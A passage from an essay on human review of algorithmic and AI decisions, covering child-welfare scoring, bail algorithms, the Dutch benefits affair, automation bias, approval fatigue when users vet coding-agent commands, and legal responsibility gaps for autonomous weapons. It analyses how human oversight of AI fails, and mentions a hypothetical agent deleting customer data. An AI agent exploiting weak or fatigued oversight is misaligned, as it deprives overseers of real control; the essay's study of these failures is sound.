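Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. After home visits, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that band. These outcomes support the workers' decisions and come from outside the model, but they cover only the families whom the hotline chose to investigate.

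De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well mainly because they still had information from the call and access to the county's records, which held the correct history even while the model was receiving zeros. Staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers could not say whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

However, the corrected score only estimated a family's long-term risk, and workers could drop a high-risk case because the caller had described nothing worth investigating. Overriding a correct label was therefore not necessarily a mistake, so the percentages cannot be used directly in the formula as *h* and *f*. Access to the case is the researchers' best explanation, and a convincing one, but they could not test it because the county did not give records to some workers and withhold them from others.

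### Judges who had the facts and misused them

Bail judges in another American city also had information that their algorithm lacked, and most of them would have done better to ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law required judges to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests before trial, and to consider other facts only as far as they bore on the risk of either. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and 54 per cent of detention recommendations, or 18 per cent overall.

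Defendants released by a lenient judge tend to have a higher misconduct rate than those released by a strict one, whatever the judges' skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They took the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released and subtracted the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share. A positive result means that the judge ranked defendants by risk less accurately than the algorithm did.

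Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. The researchers could therefore look at how misconduct rose with judges' release rates and extrapolate to a judge who released everyone at or below a given risk score.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 per cent above the usual rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

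The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Both groups worked from the same kind of report, which contained facts the algorithm did not use, including a detailed description of the charges, where the defendant lived, and sometimes a warning about mental illness or a threat to a victim. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached far more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also started detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release, although that arrest was almost no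 help in predicting what the next defendant would do.

This complicates the context objection. Most of the judges had context, but using it made their decisions less accurate because they could not tell which facts mattered. Yet the successful minority seems to have succeeded by using facts that the algorithm lacked. To correct an algorithm, a reviewer apparently needs both information about the case and a sound idea of what that information predicts. An office can supply the information, but it may find the good judges hard to identify. The researchers could estimate how many there were but generally could not say with confidence who they were.

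Bail is also an unusually narrow decision, because the law reduces it to a forecast of behaviour. A welfare official deciding whether a rule applies to a claimant is establishing a fact, which the claimant's own account may settle. The judges' poor record is therefore weaker evidence about officials who can find out the answer than about people who have to predict behaviour.

An experiment cited by Angelova and colleagues comes closer to testing the objection directly. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not, on average, make their decisions more accurate unless the predictions came with contextual information.

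### Flagged without a reason

Dutch civil servants who reviewed childcare benefit applications flagged by a model were not told why it had flagged them. The Dutch tax authorities, which administer the benefit, used the model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws largely on investigations by the Dutch data protection authority and parliament, reports that the model combined several dozen risk factors and learned from past applications that had turned out correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for manual review. A family's payments were suspended as soon as the model selected its application.

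The civil servant could label the applicant a fraudster but received no information about why the score was high. A reviewer in that position does not know whether to check the income, the hours of care or the contract with the day-care centre, so she has to look for anything wrong with the application. A missing signature on the contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything the family had received.

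Parents were the other obvious source of context, but the authorities largely closed it off. Officials asked families for more evidence, then often gave no answer when parents asked what was missing or incorrect. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and by the middle of that year some 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

The affair shows that a manual review can formally exist while the reviewer has almost no information to work with. But nobody has measured how many wrong flags a better-informed reviewer would have caught, and missing information was far from the only problem. The authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which rewarded them for seizing money whether or not the accusation was sound. The rules were also so harsh that a reviewer who knew everything about a family and faithfully applied the rule on missing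 signatures would still have sent it a bill for thousands of euros.

### What explanations of the model leave out

A natural remedy is to show reviewers the reasons for each score, which can expose a model that relies on something improper. One of the Dutch model's risk factors was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and an official who saw this might have objected. The government later argued that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty International rejected this argument.

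However, it still does not establish any facts about the family. Suppose the official had read that the application scored high because of low income, foreign citizenship and a resemblance to earlier incorrect claims. She would have learned something about the model, but not whether the child had attended the day-care centre. She would have had to ring the centre or the parents to find that out. Similarly, an accurate explanation of why the school in Minab was a target would only have repeated the outdated database entry. An explanation shows what the system took into account, but a reviewer can tell that an input is false only by comparing it with other evidence.

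Research on explanations largely supports this. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the algorithm worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) conclude from several empirical studies in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that explanations do not reliably correct people who rely on a system too much or too little. The Allegheny researchers wondered whether explanations might have hurt. If the screen had shown the figures behind each score, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

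In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test explanations on people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The centre published the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025.

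First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to return. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of these applicants, chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some chose alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The experimenters warned those given the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had added to or taken from an applicant's grade.

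The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI leaned towards women, while those with the generic AI leaned towards men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The warning and the breakdown of the grades should have been enough for anyone to discount the points for being male, but on the whole people did not.

But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate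 it. That is right when compared with people deciding alone. But the professionals probably reduced the generic AI's preference for men compared with letting it decide by itself, if only because they did not follow its advice nearly half the time.

The professionals in the experiment also lacked the Allegheny workers' main advantage, which was access to information the model didn't have. The researchers deliberately gave the model and the professionals the same information. The professionals saw only an applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and could not check references or question the applicant. The study is therefore good evidence about reviewers who understand the model but have no more information about the case than the model, and it doesn't show how much extra case knowledge would have helped.

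Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops. They considered themselves better than software at judging a person's individual situation and soft qualities, but the experiment gave them little chance to do so. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Like the Polish employment advisers, they lacked part of the legal context as well as facts about the case.

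There is still little evidence on newer systems. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that despite extensive research on fair hiring algorithms, few recruitment studies compare the fairness of people, AI and the two together. Allegheny, the bail court and the Dutch tax office all used scoring tools from the 2010s, and the Joint Research Centre trained a fairly simple model for its experiment. Today's systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks and phrase their remaining mistakes more persuasively, which by the arithmetic above should make the reviewer's job harder.

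### Why reviewers waste what they know

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In the formula, automation bias lowers *h* towards zero. A reviewer who approves everything has an *h* and an *f* of zero, so the system's errors pass through unchanged and the organisation pays for a review that has no effect. Algorithm aversion mainly raises *f*.

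Automation bias can affect experts who have the evidence in front of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. The EDPS describes a similar result from 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each on screen alongside an AI's suggested classification. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience.

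The type of task may explain why the radiologists deferred to the machine and the Joint Research Centre's professionals resisted it. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in cockpits, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. The distinction is rough, and people who distrust a machine's forecast of a stranger's behaviour may still be right. But it suggests that a single training course against over-reliance would help some reviewers and make others worse.

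Reviewers' beliefs about a system's accuracy also affect whether they look anything up. In a simulated task in *Counting the Bandages*, 30 per cent of the drafts that reviewers checked contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the instructions put the rate at 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. Across all versions of the task, reviewers corrected the mistake every time they opened the line that exposed it. The task used stylised costs and no real clients, so the percentages should not be applied to an actual office. But it shows that reviewers with full access to the relevant fact can still miss it because they have been told that the system is reliable.

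Kasneci and Kasneci hypothesize that people who use a system at work many times without trouble come to rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and that serious failures are too rare to correct their overreliance. They call the effect "calibration debt" and do not estimate how common it is.

Caseload also limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. A reviewer with 60 files and an eight-hour day has eight minutes per file. If opening and checking the underlying records takes 15 minutes, she can check 32 files properly and must approve the other 28 unchecked. If she would catch 70 per cent of the errors in the files she checks, she catches only about 37 per cent overall. She could instead spend eight minutes on every file and never open the records, but then she would have only the information the system had. That choice looks more diligent in an audit because every file gets the same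 attention. In the early weeks of the Gaza war, if Abraham's sources are right, officers reviewing Lavender's suggestions had far less than eight minutes for each.

More time does not help reviewers who have reason to fear using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists as one condition for real oversight that, where managers measure throughput, reviewers can override a system without harming their careers. The EDPS adds that operators may hesitate to override a system because it could later prove right. Reviewers who wrongly override a warning have to explain the decision, whereas they can point to the software if they follow a bad recommendation.

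There is some evidence that a recommendation can affect reviewers' decisions apart from what they believe about a case. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the added recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge who releases a defendant without a recommendation to do so bears the blame alone if something goes wrong.

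Public pressure can make reviewers follow an algorithm more often without improving outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges in competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Some laboratory research suggests that accountability reduces automation bias, but these judges were accountable to voters and deferred to the algorithm more often.

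### Approving the steps of an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands until a program works. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, for some time asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. This looks like strict control, since a human is involved at each step.

Users approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says most of the commands are probably safe and routine, but suggests that approving so many can become a habit. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe manual approval as weak, since it was explaining why it had made a mode with fewer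 interruptions the default. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, could mean either that there was little to correct or that users were not checking carefully.

For agents, the error condition depends almost entirely on *h*, because wrongly refusing a command usually causes only a short delay, while wrongly approving one might delete a customer's data. Unfortunately, *h* falls when a reviewer has already clicked "approve" a hundred times that morning. Missing context lowers it further. The request shows the next command, but whether that command is safe may depend on which files the agent changed an hour earlier or on what a folder contains. Users often hand a task to an agent so that they don't have to keep track of such things.

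Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reporting on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, describes experienced users who stop approving each action and let the agent work for longer, but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. This shift from approving to monitoring may well improve supervision, since a person who follows the direction of the work can notice a mistake that isn't visible in any single command. But it depends on the user knowing the project well enough to recognise something unusual. A newcomer who stops approving actions without that knowledge loses a check on the agent and gains nothing in return.

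It is hard to say how often either approach catches a harmful step. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise software agents, most research on human oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is conceptual, and the everyday work of overseeing these systems remains poorly documented.

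## Holding a person responsible for what they could not know

If a coding agent deletes a customer's data, the user who approved the command is easy to blame because the log records the approval. It doesn't record what the user understood, which usually matters more to a court. Judges seldom punish people, or make them pay compensation, just because they took the last step before the harm. They consider what the person knew, or what a careful person in the same position would have known. An organisation that gives one person the final approval and leaves the relevant knowledge with others therefore makes it easy to blame someone who lacked that knowledge. Some lawyers and philosophers expect that nobody will then be responsible for the harm, while others expect the person who gave the approval to be blamed.

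### How much a person has to have known

Legal responsibility comes in grades. A driver who hits a pedestrian may have acted intentionally, recklessly (he saw the risk and drove on anyway) or negligently (he missed a risk that a careful driver would have noticed). Under strict liability, which many countries apply to makers of defective products, a defendant must pay damages even without being careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They warn that blaming a person who lacked these may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

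The rules for war crimes are among the most demanding. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets the default that a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. To intend a consequence, a person must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing only that it might occur may not be enough.

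Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required state of mind. A missile crew that sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack a school. A mistake about whether a type of conduct is a crime is generally not a defence. Overseers who lack operational context may therefore escape conviction, while those who lack legal context mostly will not. Article 33 makes a narrow exception for people who were legally bound to obey an order, if they did not know it was unlawful and it was not manifestly unlawful.

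Known error rates make Article 30 harder to apply. An officer might approve targets from a list that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender, and believe that each target is probably a militant. But if the errors are independent and the officer catches none of them, the chance that a hundred approvals were all right is about 0.003 per cent (0.9¹⁰⁰). The officer can be practically certain of having approved some people who are not militants, without knowing which. Whether that meets Article 30's awareness requirement depends on whether a court considers each strike separately or the series as a whole.

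Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes a strict reading of Article 30 of the ICC Statute that excludes recklessness. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal scholar Marta Bo proposes a wider reading, counting some forms of risk-taking as the intent required for war crimes in the conduct of hostilities. A court could then convict a person who knowingly accepts the risk of an unlawful result. Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", which leaves some room for her reading. But Article 22 requires judges to construe crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour, so a defendant would have a good argument against it.

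Commanders face a lower threshold under Article 28. A military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior must have known, or have "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes. Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine assumes a relationship between a human superior and human subordinates, and that controlling a weapon is a different kind of control. This objection makes it harder to use Article 28 against a general who never asked how the software worked. Replacing the weapon with a human reviewer only partly solves the problem, because Article 28 concerns crimes that subordinates commit, and a reviewer who made an honest mistake may not have committed one.

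If people are responsible only for what they knew, they have an incentive not to find out. In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), Jonathan Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes after an autonomous weapon harms civilians. Suppose the weapon hits an ambulance. If the commander orders an inquiry and learns that the weapon confuses ambulances with troop carriers, using it near ambulances again is a knowing choice. Without an inquiry, the next strike on an ambulance may look like another unforeseeable malfunction. Users thus have a reason to neglect the monitoring and post-battle analysis that the law of armed conflict expects of them. A "should have known" rule removes much of that reason by making the failure to ask a fault in itself.

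The ICC prosecutor's office has not settled how AI affects criminal responsibility. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, the office's 2025 draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes would have applied the same principles to AI cases as to any other, including the mental element. One critic, Carpenter, objected that this does not address cases where AI leaves no human responsible. According to the American Society of International Law, the final policy recognises a need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility.

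### One wrong prescription and four people

Civil law is more flexible, and an ordinary case shows to what extent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) mentions a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not have, and a nurse who takes the blame for missing the error. The following details are invented.

A hospital buys software that recommends medicines. The software checks for allergies only in the hospital's own records, and the developer's manual mentions this. The purchasing office files the manual and tells nobody on the wards. A ward manager sets a quota of 60 approvals an hour, although opening a patient's file takes five minutes. A nurse sees a green tick beside "allergies checked" and approves penicillin for a man who arrived from another hospital that morning. His allergy appears only in a letter from that hospital, and he suffers a severe reaction.

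| Who | What they knew | What they did not know | Rule that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software misses allergies recorded elsewhere | How many transferred patients this hospital treats | Product liability, or negligence if a line in the manual was too weak a warning |
| Hospital | The software's limit and the number of transfers, but in different offices | Nothing essential | Negligence in how it introduced the software, and liability for careless employees |
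| Ward manager | One minute is too short to open a file | The gap in the allergy check | Possibly negligence, though the patient would normally sue the hospital |
| Nurse | The patient had just arrived, and she had not read his file | The tick did not cover the letter | Negligence only if a careful nurse with that screen and quota would have opened the file |

Nobody here intended harm, so crimes that require intent do not apply, although some countries punish grossly negligent killing if the patient dies. The best claim is against the hospital. No employee knew about both the gap in the software and the transfers, but negligence does not require one person to know all the facts. A court can find that a careful hospital would have connected the two.

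One common test of negligence is the Learned Hand formula, named after the American judge who set it out in 1947. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose opening a file costs £4 of a nurse's time, one unchecked approval in 2,000 causes a reaction that the file would have prevented, and the average loss is £100,000. Then P × L is £50, so the hospital should have paid the £4.

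If the nurse spends five minutes on one file, she uses up the time for four other patients and may have to explain the backlog to the manager. The same precaution is easy for the hospital but hard for her, so the outcome of a claim depends heavily on whose burden the court measures.

### The nearest human

The public often holds the operator responsible before any court has weighed the evidence. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for what the system did, despite having had limited control over it.

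One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, handed control to the pilots. The aircraft also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose, which was correct, brought the readings back into range and set off the warning again.

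The official French report cited the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. Certification rules also tended to place responsibility on the crew, because they counted the autopilot as working properly so long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

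Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover at first, and that automation has made flying much safer overall. But she argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their share of control. She says she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she thinks such perceptions can influence official findings.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software fault caused six known accidents with massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated it. Only patients' reports of pain could have alerted them, and the press blamed the computer. Elish also notes that the accidents became public only after long inquiries had identified the manufacturer's fault. Still, her cases suggest that operators escaped blame when they could see nothing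 wrong, but received it when they could see that something was wrong without knowing clearly what. A reviewer who gets slightly more context may become easier to blame without becoming much better at preventing harm.

Blame also doesn't seem to shift easily to developers. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested software that limited overseers to six, four, two or one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be, even though a person with one option has almost no choice.

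### A duty that nobody can perform

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she had reportedly been streaming a television show. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

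Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, sees her distraction as more than a personal failing. A rule that expects people to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and then intervene at the rare moment it fails demands something humans cannot reliably do. In Htin's view, merely operating such a system is therefore a "constructive breach" of duty, and whoever holds the duty is in breach from the start, even before an accident reveals it.

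This argument goes too far as an account of negligence. The usual standard is what a reasonable person could have done, and no one can stay alert indefinitely. The argument works better for duties set by legislation, since some courts treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself.

Htin also describes the opposite result. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors cannot see, the doctor's burden of verifying its findings approaches infinity. Under the Hand formula, B then exceeds P × L and nobody is negligent, so an injured patient may receive nothing. Htin argues that when the burden is undefined, courts tend to reason backwards from the accident and assume that somebody must have been careless.

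Both results come from measuring only the reviewer's burden. In the Uber case, the company could feasibly have enabled the automatic brakes or put a second person in the car. Htin therefore wants the duty to fall on those who design and deploy the system. After unexplained harm, Htin would presume the developer negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help victims, whose main difficulty is often proof. But a developer can follow every step of a general standard and still not know how rushed the nurses are in a particular hospital.

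### Tracing an outcome back to someone who understood

Philosophers can hold people responsible for what they do when they cannot think properly by tracing that responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of good judgement when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person to a whole chain of people and machines. Meaningful human control, in their account, has two necessary conditions. One, "tracking", concerns whether the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The other, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who meets both of these descriptions:

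- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must satisfy both conditions. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well and the necessary knowledge exists, because no individual satisfies both conditions. The hospital case comes close to this, since the developer understood the software and the nurse accepted responsibility for her patients, but neither did both.

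This is why they reject Roorda's confidence that NATO's procedures are enough. They draw on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, to list what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Formally assigning all this to a general does not ensure that the general can do it. A strict legal duty also does not create control if commanders don't feel that the system's actions are theirs.

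Operators also have a duty before anything goes wrong. A pilot should check before a flight whether the cockpit systems will allow the right action in an emergency, or have somebody else check. A pilot who does neither may be responsible for a later collision, even if nothing could have prevented it by then. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, so designers must make such checks reasonably easy. The nurse could have asked what the green tick covered. Whether she should have asked depends partly on whether anybody on the ward could have told her.

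Tracing requires little knowledge of the individual case. Someone could fully understand the software and accept responsibility for it, yet know nothing about the man with the allergy. Much also depends on how one reads "in a position to understand", as it does with "should have known" in Article 28. A generous reading covers almost any executive who could have asked for a briefing.

### How wide is the gap?

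The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, he argued that manufacturers normally answer for defects but cannot foresee what an unpredictable machine will do, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. The user cannot predict the machine's actions either. A UN report by Christof Heyns, discussed in Temple Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, warned of a "responsibility vacuum" if weapons become too complex for commanders, programmers or manufacturers to understand. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, finds the same gap when a human relies on an algorithm, because that person may lack the state of mind the crime requires. This case probably matters more in practice, since *Countering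 the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) reports that recent state policies treat human-machine teams as the default.

Being unable to predict a system's error is a weaker excuse for someone who knew that the system made unpredictable errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Nobody could have predicted the result, but the person chose the method and cannot blame the coin. This argument applies to whoever decided to use the system, but it is much less convincing against a reviewer who had no say in that decision.

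Existing criminal law covers some of the people who make those decisions. *War Torts*, a 2016 article by Rebecca Crootof, treats as easy the case of someone who recklessly deploys, in a city, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The case would be harder at the ICC on the strict reading of Article 30, though Article 22 allows that conduct may be criminal under international law independently of the Statute. Article 25 also covers a person who commits a crime through somebody else, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", so a commander who knowingly gives civilian targets to an unsuspecting reviewer is not protected by the reviewer's innocence. Crootof's hard case is the one in which nobody acted wilfully.

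For that case, she proposes making states pay for serious violations, as companies pay for accidents. Article 25 of the Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states, and *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that a state always remains responsible because its commanders must authorise weapons lawfully. If armed forces ever field systems that can rewrite their own rules of operation, the article suggests treating those systems like organs of the state. Like the claim against the hospital, state responsibility does not require finding one guilty person. But it does require a forum that can hear the claim and a state that will comply, and the US government rejected the UN mission's findings on the Minab school.

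Compensating people without holding anyone personally responsible may be acceptable after a hospital accident, but it is less acceptable after a killing, when victims' families often want someone to answer for it. The seriousness of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on what people want from responsibility. Those who deny the gap are often thinking of compensation, while those who fear it are thinking of punishment.

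A named reviewer can also be useful without being to blame. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a named official with a duty to reply, access to the file and the power to reopen the case would have given parents someone to take their unanswered questions to, even if that official had played no part in the original decision. The official would not need to have known the facts beforehand, but the employer must not treat naming someone as a substitute for its own liability. The EDPS cautions that adding a human should not serve to "deflect accountability" for a system's decisions.

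### Oversight as a way of managing liability

Some of the reasons organisations want a human reviewer have little to do with catching errors. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) that researchers wrongly treat oversight as one thing. He separates three roles that legal regimes create for the overseer: final decision-maker, system operator and "supply chain input". Each role puts the overseer in a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation, which affects who is accountable. The Polish employment advisers fit the first role, and the warehouse operator watching a dashboard fits the second. Staff whom a contractor hires to check outputs in bulk seem to fit the third, and they are likely to be furthest from the facts of a case and the people it affects.

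On this account, oversight rules give managers a way to balance compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. That would explain why such rules remain popular even though, on Goldenfein's reading of the studies, oversight consistently fails to improve performance. His reading is too pessimistic, since the Allegheny hotline workers did correct many faulty scores, and he criticises much of the research as highly stylised. But the explanation can hold even if oversight sometimes works, because it depends only on organisations benefiting from having a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer catches anything.

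Legislators can strengthen that motive by accident. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. A company could have escaped its rules by describing a system as having a human in the loop, without saying what that human did. The paper also quotes the policy researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". Neither point shows how often organisations appoint reviewers for this purpose. Their internal records might help answer that, by showing whether reviewers had the time and files to do the job or were only asked to sign.

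## Why phrases about human control are hard to turn into rules

Even if internal records show that an organisation only wanted its reviewer to sign, a court can do little with them unless some rule demanded more. For weapons, campaigners and many governments want that rule to require "meaningful human control". The NGO Article 36 meant the phrase to start a discussion, and still called it a "placeholder" in a later paper, *Evaluating human control*. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, found nearly as many understandings of the phrase as writers on the subject. One state might take it to mean that a person approves each action of the weapon, another that a person can veto those actions, and a third that people wrote the software. All three could sign the same declaration and still build quite different weapons.

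### Five questions for a rule

A speed limit is about as complete as a rule can be. It binds the driver, who must not exceed 50 kilometres an hour on a given stretch of road. A camera can prove a breach, and a fine follows. Lawyers distinguish a rule of this kind from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which leaves a court to decide afterwards how fast was too fast. The standard is looser, but it still binds the driver at the wheel. A workable rule about human control has to answer the same questions:

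1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do?
3. When must they do it?
4. How can somebody else check that they did?
5. What follows if they did not?

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a loitering weapon, which circles over an area and attacks when its sensors find a target. It has one hour to destroy any armoured vehicles within ten square kilometres of farmland. It destroys two, then hits a tractor and kills the driver. An inspector has to decide whether the commander had meaningful control.

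### How the main definitions apply to the tractor

Article 36 set out three requirements in 2013, which had become four elements by 2016. According to Article 36 (2016), the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place of use. A human must judge and act in time, with some potential to intervene later. Finally, the commander must be accountable, and so must the people who produce the weapon and the information.

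For the tractor, the most important information is the weapon's target profile, meaning the types of object it will treat as targets, whether or not the commander wants to hit them. If the sensors look for the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, the inspector can ask whether the commander knew that a working tractor looks similar, and whether anyone checked for farmers. But the four elements do not specify how much the commander needed to know. Article 36 concedes that it is unclear what level of information about the context is "sufficient".

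Article 36 is more definite about who must exercise control and when. The law of armed conflict places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Article 36 holds that the same people must exercise control and, as in 2013, that they must do so over each individual attack. It is harder to settle how large an attack can be. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but fears that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single judgement covers a whole operation.

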